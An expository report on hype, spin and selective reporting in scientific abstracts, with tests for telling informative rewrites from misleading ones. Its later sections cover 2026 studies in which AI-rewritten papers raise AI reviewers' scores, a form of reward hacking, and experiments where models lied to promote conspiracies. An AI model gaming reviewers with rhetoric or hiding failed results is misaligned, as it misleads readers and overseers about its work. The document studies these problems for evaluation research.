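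Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, applied the list to 136,615 abstracts that appeared in *PNAS*, *Science* and *Nature* between 1991 and 2023. An average abstract had 180 words, about 1.5 of them on the list. Papers with more promotional abstracts had more citations and more attention. The table shows the increase that went with one extra percentage point of promotional words, or about two words per abstract:

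| Outcome | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per year | 14% | 9% |
| Views in the last 180 days | 37% | 16% |
| Views per year since 2013 | 37% | 14% |
| Mentions on Twitter/X | 12% | 4% |
| All online mentions | 11% | 5% |

The controls include the journal, year, field, number of authors and length of the abstract. Adding them more than halved every figure except the one for citations. Without the controls, promotional wording explained only about 1.5% of the variation in citations, by the study's approximate measure.

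These figures do not show that adding two promotional words to an abstract would bring it more citations. Nobody varied the wording, so something else could explain both the wording and the citations. Authors with a striking result have more reason to call it unprecedented, and other researchers have more reason to cite it. The topic could also matter, and the controls only sort science into three broad areas. One area contains 105,177 of the papers, so the controls cannot separate a fashionable branch of biology from a less popular one.

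Stavrova and colleagues leave open whether promotional words reflect the quality of the work or an attempt to attract attention. But they treat the association as an effect when they calculate that adding two such words to an average paper "amounts to an additional 33.6 citations" over 16 years. That calculation uses the 14% figure. The 9% figure from the model with controls would give about 22 additional citations.

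The association between promotional words and citations has weakened over time, while their association with online mentions has grown. Readers may have become used to promotional words. PLOS Blogs describes a similar idea called semantic bleaching, in which a word loses its stronger meaning through overuse.

An association between promotional words and citations can affect a citation-based reward even if the words don't cause the citations. The judge that Tong and colleagues built could have learned to favor promotional words, careful prose, or both.

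### Promotional words in grant applications

In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue that promotional language reflects how innovative an idea really is and helps convey its merits. Their data include 13,520 successful and unsuccessful grant applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, 2,649 to the NIH and 561 to the US National Science Foundation.

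Among the Novo Nordisk applications, a one-percentage-point increase in the share of promotional words was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after controlling for the applicant's track record and other factors. The predicted chance of funding rose from about 11% for the least promotional applications to 21% for the most promotional.

The researchers measured innovativeness from each application's references, giving higher scores to applications that cited unusual combinations of earlier work. One extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with a score 1.4 points higher. Funded projects whose applications had a higher share of promotional words also led to papers in journals with higher impact factors, which measure how often other researchers cite a journal's articles.

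The argument for this view is reasonable. An applicant has no results to show yet, and a reviewer from a neighboring field may not know that nobody has tried the idea. If applicants wrote "unprecedented" only when it was true, the word would save the reviewer a search. It would then be informative, so it wouldn't count as hype under the definition used here.

However, the link between promotional words and innovativeness is weak. Half of the applications scored more than 6 points above or below the median, so a difference of 1.4 points is of little use for judging any one of them. If promotional words won grants by conveying innovativeness, more innovative applications should have won more often, but innovativeness had no statistically significant association with funding. Reviewers may have recognized a kind of innovation that cannot be detected from references, but the study did not measure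 it.

Peng and colleagues also ran a computer experiment to explore how the promotional words might work. A program replaced them with randomly chosen neutral synonyms, so that "revolutionary innovation" might become "different innovation", and repeated this 100 times for each application. The researchers then used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, to score how positive each version sounded. They had tuned it on about 1,000 grant sentences that three people had labeled positive, neutral or negative. Replacing all the promotional words lowered the positive score for 88% of the NSF applications and 92% of the NIH ones.

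This result was almost guaranteed, because the linguists who compiled the list looked for words that express a value judgment, mostly a positive one. Replacing those words with neutral ones should make a text sound less positive. The replacements also changed the meaning in places, since a "different" innovation is not necessarily important. No reviewer read either version, and Peng and colleagues call the algorithm only a surrogate for human readers.

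The funding data also give some reason to doubt that a positive tone explains the association between promotional words and funding. Tone, as scored by SciBERT, predicted funding when it was the main variable in the model, but not once the researchers added the share of promotional words.

Peng and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to papers, which have results to present. They also expect scientists' honesty to limit the misuse of promotional words. An AI system rewarded for citations or funding may lack that restraint, and words like "revolutionary" could then become as uninformative as polished prose.

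### Experiments that added hype

In *Impact of hype on clinicians' evaluation of trials*, Millar and Budgell (2023) report a small pilot experiment that varied only the hype. They took four hype-free abstracts of clinical trials in spinal care and added six promotional phrases to each, such as "carefully designed", "convincing evidence" and "this is the first study to".

Twelve chiropractic clinicians each read two original abstracts and two with hype added, but never both versions of the same abstract. They rated each study from 0 to 10 for rigor, novelty, the researchers' competence and their own likelihood of applying the findings. The hyped versions scored about a point higher for novelty and slightly lower on the other measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Only five of the clinicians mentioned any of the added phrases when they answered open questions about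 each abstract.

Millar and Budgell then began a larger randomized trial with chiropractic students in the UK, the US and Canada. Their interim report, *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, covers the 36 students who had taken part by January 2025. The estimated effect of hype was 0.067 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. They do not appear to have published a final result.

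An estimate near zero from 36 students doesn't rule out a modest effect. In the pilot, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the students' ratings varied as much, comparing 72 hyped abstracts with 72 originals could easily miss a half-point difference. As in the pilot, the estimated effect was larger for novelty, this time by about half a point, though chance could explain that too.

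Even a clear effect on novelty ratings would be hard to interpret, because the experiment tested a mixture of pure praise and phrases with content about the research. "This is the first study to" is a factual claim, and a reader who believes it should rate the study as more novel. "Convincing evidence" is a judgment about the results, which would be an overclaim if they were weak.

### Experiments with spin

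The best-known experiment on spin tested a more serious distortion. Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, collected abstracts with spin in their conclusions from cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain any benefit. They rewrote each abstract without spin and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one version or the other.

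Much of this spin was selective framing. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* lists incomplete reporting of the main result, selective reporting of favorable secondary results and a focus on subgroups of patients who seemed to benefit. Promotional wording was less common; according to PLOS Blogs, the researchers removed it from only 6 of their 30 abstracts.

Clinicians who read the spun abstracts rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.9 for those who read the versions without spin. The difference was 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the true effect could be very small or fairly large. The spun abstracts also made the trials seem less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1), so readers apparently had some doubts about the trials even though they thought better of the treatment. Spin also made clinicians more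 interested in reading the full article (5.1 against 4.3).

Boutron and colleagues changed several parts of each abstract at once, so their experiment does not show which changes misled people. In *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017) changed only the conclusion. They randomly assigned 622 primary care physicians in Japan to read an abstract with either an overstated or an accurate conclusion. Both versions clearly reported the results for the trial's main outcomes.

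The overstated conclusions raised the rated benefit by only 0.07 points out of 10, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.42. The physicians also rated them almost a full point less valid, so many physicians seem to have noticed the mismatch. However, the test was mild. One of the five "overstated" conclusions stated that the treatment did not relieve the main symptoms and added only that it might slightly improve sleep and depression.

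Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) found a much larger effect in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*. They wrote several versions of an abstract for a made-up trial of two imaginary back pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil. Every version gave Naranex the same advantage, 1.31 points on a 24-point disability scale. The p-value was 0.04 in half the versions and 0.06 in the others. It measures how easily chance alone could produce a difference at least that large, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

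Half of the abstracts also contained spin. Their title announced that Naranex had improved patients' condition, and the text stressed favorable results for women and for patients who took their medication as directed. It also used phrases such as "much better". The 297 people who completed the study, most of them health students, rated their agreement with the statement that Naranex is better than Bulofil, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The median ratings were:

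| Reported result | Without spin | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant (p = 0.06) | 1 | 6 |
| Significant (p = 0.04) | 7 | 7 |

Spin moved readers from flat disagreement to near-complete agreement when the result was not significant. It had no visible effect when the result was significant, but those readers were at the top of the scale even without spin.

The rating of 1 may be too low, though. The estimated difference favored Naranex in every version, and a p-value of 0.06 does not show that two drugs work equally well. The abstract without spin repeatedly reported no statistically significant difference, and most readers seem to have taken this to mean no difference at all. A careful reader would have been unsure and given a rating closer to 4. Part of the five-point gap may therefore come from the abstract without spin making readers too skeptical.

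Jankowski and colleagues' spun abstract misled most readers even though it included the p-value and confidence interval for the main result. The physicians in the Japanese experiment may have done better because they were also given the result in words. In the example that Shinohara and colleagues print, the results section includes a statement that the main outcomes "were not significantly different" between the groups. Jankowski and colleagues' spun abstract had no such statement. Practicing physicians may also be harder to mislead than students.

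Other experiments leave the size of the effect uncertain. In *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?*, Khanpara and Prakash (2021) wrote about their own, much smaller trial with physiotherapists in India. PLOS Blogs reports that spin again affected readers' views of the treatment. *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* (2026) reports an online experiment with clinicians and researchers in clinical psychology. Its estimate of the effect was 0.54, with an interval from −0.02 to 1.06, so the result is compatible with a modest effect or with none.

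Spin probably misleads readers more than flattering adjectives do, because some of the spin experiments found clear effects and the hype experiments found none. But the hype experiments were much smaller, and none of the trials compared the two directly. The participants and questions also differed. The questions in the spin experiments were mainly about whether the treatment worked, while Millar and Budgell asked about novelty, rigor, competence and willingness to use the findings.

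The hype experiments may also have used abstracts in which hype could make little difference. In the example that Millar and Budgell print, the new exercise program clearly outperformed the traditional one, so readers already had good reason to rate it highly. Jankowski and colleagues also found no effect of spin when the result was significant. A fairer test would add flattering adjectives to the abstract of a trial that failed.

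Version P is harder to resist than the overstated conclusions in the Japanese experiment because it omits the results that would contradict it. The physicians in that experiment could check each conclusion against the main results in the same abstract.

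## Three tests for whether better presentation informs or misleads

To find out whether a rewrite informed readers or only impressed them, researchers can check whether readers' beliefs became more accurate, whether the rewrite helped strong research more than weak research, and whether the effect would last if readers knew about the changes. None of these tests catches everything, and a rewrite can pass one while failing another.

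### The accuracy test

A change passes the accuracy test if it moves readers' beliefs toward what the full experimental record supports. In the invented example, the agent's method helped on three of five datasets. Suppose readers want to know the chance that it will help on a new dataset of the same kind. Suppose also that before reading they consider every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. A formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace then gives the chance of another success after s successes in n tests:

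chance = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The full record supports a chance of (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 0.57. The three versions of the paper lead readers to these estimates:

| Version | What readers take from it | Estimated chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| U (obscure) | Nothing, because they give up | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.07 |
| C (clear) | Three successes in five tests | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0 |
| P (successes only) | Three successes in three tests | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.23 |

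If researchers cite a method more when they have more confidence in it, version P will get the most citations, followed by C and then U. The order by accuracy is C, U, P. A system trained to maximize citations would therefore learn to write version P, which leaves readers worst informed. A patient reader of version U would also arrive at 0.57, but more slowly.

The test compares readers' beliefs with the record, not with later results. If the method works on the next dataset, readers of version P will have made the better prediction, but only by luck, because nothing in the record justified their confidence.

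The ranking of versions U and P depends on what readers believed beforehand. Someone who has watched many promising methods fail might start at 0.25, as if they had already seen one success and three failures. The formula then becomes (s + 1) / (n + 4), and the whole record gives an estimate of 0.44. Readers who give up on version U stay at 0.25, an error of 0.19, while readers of version P reach 0.57, an error of 0.13, so P now ranks above U. Version C ranks first whatever the starting estimate, because it contains the whole record.

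This test is harder to use on real projects because someone has to decide what the record supports. Experts may disagree about whether five datasets are typical of the ones people care about, or whether a bug spoiled one of the runs. Like any comprehension test, it can also miss errors that its questions don't cover, such as readers overestimating how much the method helps.

### The difference test

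For the difference test, researchers make the same kind of change to well-supported and poorly supported work and compare the effects on readers:

D = (gain for strong work) − (gain for weak work)

Clear writing should make D positive, because it makes both flaws and merits easier to see. Praise that has nothing to do with the results should lift both projects about equally, so D should be near zero. Hiding failures should make D negative, because weak projects have more failures to hide. To run this test, researchers only need to know which project has better support, not exactly what readers ought to believe.

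Suppose one agent's method helped on all five datasets and another agent's method helped on only one. With the uniform prior, readers' estimates would be:

| How the agents write | Strong project (5 of 5) | Weak project (1 of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Obscurely, as in U | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clearly, as in C | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Successes only, as in P | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Rewriting the obscure papers clearly raises the strong project by 0.36 and lowers the weak one by 0.21, so D is 0.57. Cutting the failures from the clear papers has no effect on the strong project and raises the weak one by 0.38, so D is −0.38. If the agents instead turn the obscure papers directly into clear ones that report only successes, D is 0.19, because readers can see that five successes are more than one. Selective framing can therefore pass the difference test if the original draft is unclear enough. A fair test should compare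 a rewrite with a clear and complete version of the same paper.

*Idea Technology and Ideology* describes an experiment of this kind on jargon, in which Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins asked people to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings. Some of the explanations included neuroscience that was irrelevant to their logic. Non-experts rated the versions with neuroscience higher, and the effect was especially large for the bad explanations, so D was negative. Experts thought the added neuroscience made the good explanations worse.

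It is unclear how reliable this effect is. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that attempts to replicate it had mostly failed. In their own experiments, people judged the same neuroscience study sound when its outcome agreed with their existing beliefs and poor when it didn't. In a difference test, the strong project therefore shouldn't also be the one with the more welcome conclusion.

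*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories, with instructions that allowed lying. The models could both raise and lower belief in the conspiracies. The experiments found no consistent advantage for the truth, although arguing against a conspiracy produced more large changes of mind. Participants rated the models as more informative when they argued for the conspiracy. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. The models chose their claims as well as their wording, so the experiments didn't test presentation alone, but they suggest that persuasive skill helps both true and false claims unless something keeps the model accurate.

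The back pain experiment by Jankowski and colleagues is a poor difference test, because the two results had almost equal support and the significant one already had the top rating without spin, so spin could not raise it. Spin raised the median rating of the non-significant result by five points, which gives a D of −5. A similar lack of room to improve may partly explain why the automatic revisions by Zhao and colleagues helped borderline papers more than clear accepts.

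D can be positive even when an edit exaggerates. If an edit raised belief in the strong project from 0.86 to 0.95 and in the weak one from 0.29 to 0.34, D would be 0.04, even if readers now believed too much about both. A harmless edit can also produce a negative D, for example when the strong paper was already clear and the weak one was so badly written that readers had underrated it. Researchers can reduce this second problem by starting from one sound project, planting an error in a copy of it, and making the same edits to both.

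### The disclosure test

A change passes the disclosure test if it would have the same effect on readers who knew what was changed and why. An editor could tell readers of version C, "We rewrote the abstract so that you could find the result more easily," and they would have no reason to change their minds. An honest editor of version P would have to say, "We left out two datasets on which the method failed, because you would have thought less of it." Readers would then lower their estimate from 0.80 to 0.57.

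The test draws on a philosophical distinction between rational persuasion, which works by giving people reasons, and manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews several competing accounts of manipulation. Some define it as hidden influence. Alan Strudler describes it as changing a person's behavior through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Other accounts treat it as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason. The disclosure test fits the first view, while the accuracy test is closer to the second.

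Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude includes a version of the disclosure test. The company considers it "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude is trying to influence people in ways it would not be comfortable sharing, or that would upset them if they found out. The constitution also lists selective emphasis and technically true statements among the ways to create a false impression, so version P would break its rules.

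The main objection to hidden-influence accounts is that people often manipulate one another openly. The Stanford entry gives the examples of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard for the target to miss. Hype is just as visible, and a reader may know that an author wrote "groundbreaking" to impress people and still come away slightly impressed. So an effect that survives disclosure is not always legitimate.

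Harmless influences can also fail the test. People dress up for job interviews, although one good suit is poor evidence of how someone will work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it would be odd to call this manipulation. A neat layout might make a research team seem more careful. If the team said it chose the layout for that reason, the effect might disappear, even if no reader had formed a false belief about the experiments.

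Disclosure can also change opinions for reasons unrelated to the edit. Akpinar and colleagues found an effect of beliefs about AI involvement, so a note that an AI model had edited the paper could lower ratings even if the edit was honest. It would be better to describe the changes ("we shortened the sentences") without naming who made them, or to give every group the same note about AI.

Another objection is that authors can't avoid influencing readers, since they have to put something first. A surgeon must describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that patients are more willing to agree when they hear the survival rate. The Stanford entry replies that a job applicant on a crowded subway can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle the applicant to bump a rival out of the door on purpose. The disclosure test gives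 a sensible answer for framing, because a patient who learns why the surgeon mentioned survival can work out the fatality rate and see whether the operation still seems worthwhile.

The "why" is the hardest part of the test to apply to an AI system, because a system in training may not intend to mislead anyone. The Stanford entry describes an algorithm that tries out many versions of a website and keeps whichever produce more of some behavior. It could easily end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons, which does not require an intention to deceive. Claudia Mills similarly describes a manipulator as treating reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Training on citations alone works much like this, because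 only the reward affects what the system learns.

An honest disclosure for such a system would describe how it selected the text, for example, "The system wrote 40 titles, and we kept the one with the highest predicted citations." Readers would then know that nobody chose the title for its accuracy, though not whether it is misleading.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent has repeated its tests many times with the same outcome, but writes that the method "may perhaps have improved" accuracy on three datasets. An editor changes this to "improved". Readers of the original would have been less confident than the record justified, so the edit passes the accuracy test, even though making them more confident could look like persuasion. It would also survive disclosure, because the editor made it on the grounds that the repeated tests agreed. Anthropic's constitution treats too little confidence as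 a fault, as well as too much. However, an editor who deletes "may perhaps" from every paper will also delete it from papers based on a single lucky run. That policy raises readers' confidence in strong and weak work alike, so it fails the difference test even though some of the edits are improvements.

A vivid example can be true and still mislead. Suppose a system for reading medical scans catches 4% of the tumors that older software misses. Its developers test it on 100 scans with such tumors and open their paper with a picture of one it found. Readers who remember the picture may think the system finds most such tumors. But almost any system could supply a picture like this. Even with a 4% success rate, the chance of finding at least one tumor in 100 scans is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%.

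A presentation can be vivid without misleading readers. The Stanford entry points out that graphic warnings about smoking don't seem clearly manipulative, even when they contain no new information. On Robert Noggle's version of the trickery account, people make a mistake when they focus too much on something less relevant. The developers could keep the picture and add a caption stating that it shows one of four successes in 100 attempts.

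A bold title can draw more people to a careful abstract while misleading those who read only the title. Suppose version C's abstract appears under the title "A method that improves accuracy", and that people who see only the title reach the same estimate as readers of version P, 0.80, which is 0.23 too high. If 10 of every 100 people go on to read the abstract and reach an accurate estimate, the average error across all 100 is 0.9 × 0.23, or about 0.21. With an uninformative title, perhaps only two in 100 would read on, but the other 98 would stay at 0.50 and the average error would be about 0.07. The bold title brings five times as many people to an accurate belief but misleads the other 90. A test that shows every participant both the title and the abstract would not detect this harm.

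Readers may also discount titles because they know titles leave out qualifications, in which case the title does less damage than these numbers suggest. A title such as "When does the method improve accuracy?" could avoid the problem, and may attract readers without giving them a wrong answer.

Simplification is difficult because the same sentence can help newcomers and mislead experts. Suppose a method helped on three sets of photographs and failed on two sets of line drawings, and the paper reports that "gains were confined to natural-image corpora". A newcomer may not understand this, but an expert who works with drawings will know to avoid the method. A simpler version, "The method helped on most of the image collections we tried", teaches the newcomer something but may lead the expert to waste a month on the method. An average over all readers could hide the expert's loss, so researchers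 should report readers' accuracy separately for newcomers and experts.

Experimenters should also avoid relying on whether readers found the text clear. Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, argues that people treat the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have investigated enough. An expert who has that feeling may never look at the results table. The feeling is also a poor guide to how good an explanation is. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people preferred explanations that were longer or that added an empty label for the thing explained. Experimenters can instead ask factual questions and record whether readers choose to check the details. In this example the author can serve both groups, because "The method helped with photographs but not with line drawings" is both simple and precise.

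### Why skeptical readers do not always force disclosure

Version P works only on readers who do not suspect an omission. In a well-known argument that economists call unraveling, suspicious readers can force authors to reveal everything. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces the argument to work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981.

Suppose everyone knows that each agent ran five tests, and authors can prove any results they choose to report. Under the uniform prior, every number of successes from zero to five is equally likely, so readers who see a paper with no results would expect 2.5 successes on average. Authors with three, four or five successes therefore do better by reporting them. Readers then conclude that silent authors have zero, one or two successes, an average of one, so authors with two successes report as well. The average among silent authors falls to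 half a success, so authors with one success also report. Only authors with no successes stay silent, and readers infer that silence means zero successes. Similarly, readers of version P who knew about the five tests would infer that two had failed and arrive at 0.57.

This argument fails when readers don't know how many tests there were and authors can't prove that they have nothing more to show. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* credits the point to several papers. In a 1985 model by Dye, the author may have no evidence, and an author with bad evidence can pretend to have none. In a 2003 model by Shin, the author has a set of successes and failures and can reveal any part of it, as in version P.

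A small calculation shows what happens to careful readers in this situation. Suppose half of all agents run three tests and half run five, and all of them report only their successes. A reader sees three. The chance of three successes in three tests is 1/4 under the uniform prior, and the chance of exactly three in five is 1/6. The reader should therefore think it 60% likely that the agent ran three tests and 40% likely that it ran five. The estimated chance of success on a new dataset is

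0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.57 = 0.71

This is the best estimate the reader can make, but it is wrong for both kinds of agent. The agent that hid two failures deserves 0.57 and gets 0.71. The agent that ran only three tests and succeeded every time deserves 0.80, but it also gets 0.71 because it can't prove that it hid nothing.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that the power to hide results can hurt the person who has it. In the paper's model, an expert runs one public experiment and may then run private ones, reporting only the outcomes that help. In the main example, the audience can respond in three ways, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the expert. The audience chooses the response worth 2 when the chance of a good state of the world is between one third and two thirds.

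An expert whose public experiment leaves the audience's belief at one half could privately run a decisive experiment and report the result only if it is good. The response would then rise from 2 to 3 when the state is good and stay at 2 when it is bad. But the audience may suspect this and treat silence as bad news. Dai and colleagues prove that when an expert could gain from hiding results this way, and the audience is uncertain enough about how many experiments are possible, the expert does worse than if they could promise to run no more. If the audience knows the maximum number, the expert can avoid this problem by disclosing that many experiments, even if some are uninformative, to prove that nothing is missing.

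Clinical trial results are not always reported on time, even when the law requires it. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only 40.9% of 4,209 trials met a one-year deadline for submitting results to the US authorities.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that unraveling can also fail when readers have only a few possible responses. Suppose that everyone again knows there were five tests, and that a reviewer accepts a paper if the chance of success on a new dataset is at least 0.6. With full reporting, only authors with four or five successes would be accepted. But if everyone with two or more successes writes "The method helped on at least two datasets," the average chance for this group is 0.64, so the reviewer accepts them all. The authors with four or five successes could prove that they did better, but they have no reason to, since their papers are accepted anyway.

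Authors may also stay silent because reporting has downsides, such as taking up space in the paper or giving up an advantage over competitors. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that these downsides can prevent full disclosure only if they are large compared with the benefit of reporting. Adding two numbers to an abstract has very little downside, so this is a poor excuse for version P.

Real readers are often less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player could share private information with another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others were not skeptical enough when information was withheld unless they received repeated feedback. Readers of research rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out which results an author left out.

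Some readers make the opposite mistake and discount everything. Suppose they have seen so much selective reporting that they add two hidden failures to every paper. They count version C, which reports all five tests, as three successes in seven and reach 4/9, or 0.44, which gives the honest author too little credit. They count version P as three successes in five and reach 0.57, which is what the record supports.

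For these readers, version P passes the accuracy test and version C fails it. Version P also passes the disclosure test, because a note about the two missing failures would only confirm what readers had assumed. But it fails the difference test, because an agent whose method succeeded in three out of three tests would write the same sentence. Readers would give that method 0.57 too, although it deserves 0.80. Exaggerating to offset readers' distrust can therefore make one paper's readers more accurate while making papers in general less informative. It also gives readers a reason to add a third hidden failure next time. A complete public log of the agent's runs would work better, because readers could then stop adding failures and believe version C.

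## How AI reviewers respond when only the wording changes

Experiments with human readers usually need a separate group for each version of a text, because people who have read one version already know the results when they start the next. But a researcher can give the same AI model both versions in separate sessions, and it will review each without memory of the other. The model can also review hundreds of whole papers, whereas most of the experiments with people used a handful of abstracts.

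Three studies from 2026 measured how AI reviewers respond to content-preserving rewrites, which change a paper's wording but are meant to keep its substance. If such a rewrite raises the score, a system rewarded by that reviewer can increase its reward without doing better research. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean the rewrite fooled the reviewer, because the new version may be easier to understand or make slightly different claims, or the original may have scored low by chance.

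### Six aspects of rhetoric in 120 papers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, selected 120 submissions to the ICLR 2026 conference, spread evenly over six bands of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then rewrote each paper, changing one aspect of its rhetoric at a time. For each aspect, they produced a "positive" version, with more assertive claims of novelty, for example, and a "negative" version, with more cautious claims. Five AI reviewers scored the originals and the 2,880 rewrites on a ten-point scale, without knowing which were which.

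The table shows the average change from the original across both rewriters, all five reviewers and two review prompts. The last column gives the number of papers whose positive version had a higher average score than the negative one.

| Aspect | Positive version | Change | Negative version | Change | Positive higher (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | Stresses the reported comparisons | +0.29 | Plays them down | −0.30 | 116 |
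| Novelty stance | Assertive | +0.19 | Cautious | −0.35 | 117 |
| Scope | Broader | +0.14 | Tied to the tested settings | −0.29 | 113 |
| Contributions | Stated explicitly | +0.19 | Woven into the narrative | +0.05 | 79 |
| Technical style | More formal | +0.14 | Plainer | +0.03 | 73 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | More sophisticated | +0.02 | Simpler | +0.01 | 62 |

Evidence framing had the largest effect. The two versions differed by 0.59 points on average, and by 13 percentage points in their chance of scoring at least 6, which the researchers treat as a weak accept. The framing of novelty and scope also mattered, mostly because the cautious and narrow versions lost points. Vocabulary made almost no difference, so a system trained on these reviewers' scores would have little reason to prefer long words. Averaged over all 12 kinds of rewrite, scores hardly changed, so rewriting a paper did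 not in itself help.

These effects are modest, and the economists in the experiment by Feld and colleagues reacted just as strongly to professional editing.

The reviewers also scored presentation, soundness and contribution separately. The two versions with different evidence framing differed by only 0.04 points on presentation, compared with 0.19 on soundness and 0.25 on contribution, even though a change in wording might be expected to affect mainly presentation. The reviewers apparently judged the papers that stressed their evidence to be better science rather than better written.

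This may explain why a stricter prompt did not solve the problem. It required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. Scores of the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points on average, a larger change than any rewording produced, but the reviewers did not become consistently less sensitive to rhetoric. The gap between the two evidence versions grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points. If a reviewer mistakes emphasis for stronger evidence, its scientific assessment would change, so the instruction would not stop it from rewarding the emphasis. Part of the increase could also have arisen because one reviewer, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, gave 104 of the 120 originals at least 8 points under the standard prompt, which left little room for higher scores.

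Models differed widely around these averages. Scores rose by 0.44 points when Claude Opus 4.8 stressed the evidence in its rewrites, but by only 0.14 when GPT-5.5 did, so the change depends on the rewriter as well as the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 usually scored rewrites below the originals, whether they stressed the evidence or played it down. Under the standard prompt, it took 0.31 points off the GPT-5.5 versions that stressed the evidence and 0.44 off those that played it down. Like most other reviewers, it therefore preferred the versions that stressed the evidence to those that played it down.

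### Confident, cautious and native-like English

*Style over Substance?* uses a larger sample and tests fewer kinds of change. Its sample is 504 submissions, also from ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote four versions of each paper. Two differed in how much confidence they expressed, and the other two imitated native and non-native academic English, both with correct grammar. Six AI reviewers then scored them.

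Native-like English made little difference. Depending on the reviewer, the native-like version won 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the other, and none of these results was statistically significant. Four of the six reviewers gave native-like writing slightly higher clarity scores, but this had no visible effect on their overall ratings, which is roughly how a fair reviewer should behave. When the researchers told the reviewers to give style substantial weight, GPT-5.5 preferred the native-like version 6.8 times as often as the non-native-like one, so the rewrites differed enough for a biased reviewer to notice.

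Confidence mattered much more. All six reviewers preferred the confident version to the cautious one, by ratios from 1.3 to 7.0. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the strongest preference, would have accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the cautious version of 2.8%. Every reviewer also scored the confident version higher for soundness, significance and evidence, but only three scored it higher for clarity.

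The ratios exclude ties and don't show how far the scores moved. GPT-5.5 gave both versions the same score 72% of the time, and its average scores for the two differed by only 0.14 points. When the researchers had it review the same text repeatedly, its scores typically varied by about half a point. The preference is real on average, but random variation between reviews may affect a single paper's score more than tone does.

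### Revisions aimed at a higher score

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested a looser kind of rewriting, in which an AI model received a paper and an AI review of it, then revised the paper to earn a higher score. They used 60 ICLR 2026 papers and 24 combinations of prompt, rewriter and reviewer. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and every reviewer raised more scores than it lowered.

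This experiment resembles the training of an AI research system more closely than the other two, because the rewrites were meant to please a judge. But it measures the judge's response to wording less well, because the rewriter had a list of the reviewer's complaints and was told to fill gaps and deepen the analysis. One of the four prompts also included an explicit instruction to use wording that would sway an AI reviewer. The 0.45-point gain could therefore come from clearer explanations, more flattering language, answers to the reviewer's questions or new claims.

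GPT models did all the rewriting, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than the Claude reviewer did. Baumann and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that language models favor their own output. Part of the gain may therefore disappear when the reviewer is not a GPT model.

### A penalty for heavy hedging

The contrast between confident and cautious papers could mean that AI reviewers reward confidence, or that they punish caution. The cautious rewrites in *Style over Substance?* changed the amount of hedging far more than the confident ones did. The researchers counted hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", and boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates". The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. In a 6,000-word paper, that is about 9 hedges in the original, 5 in the confident version and 82 in the cautious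 one.

The average scores suggest that the hedges accounted for most of the difference. The "ordinary tone" column below gives the non-native-like versions, which had about as many hedges and boosters as the originals.

| Reviewer | Original | Ordinary tone | Confident | Cautious | Confident preferred to cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.7× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 7.0× |
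| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 1.3× |
| Gemma 3 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 6.0× |
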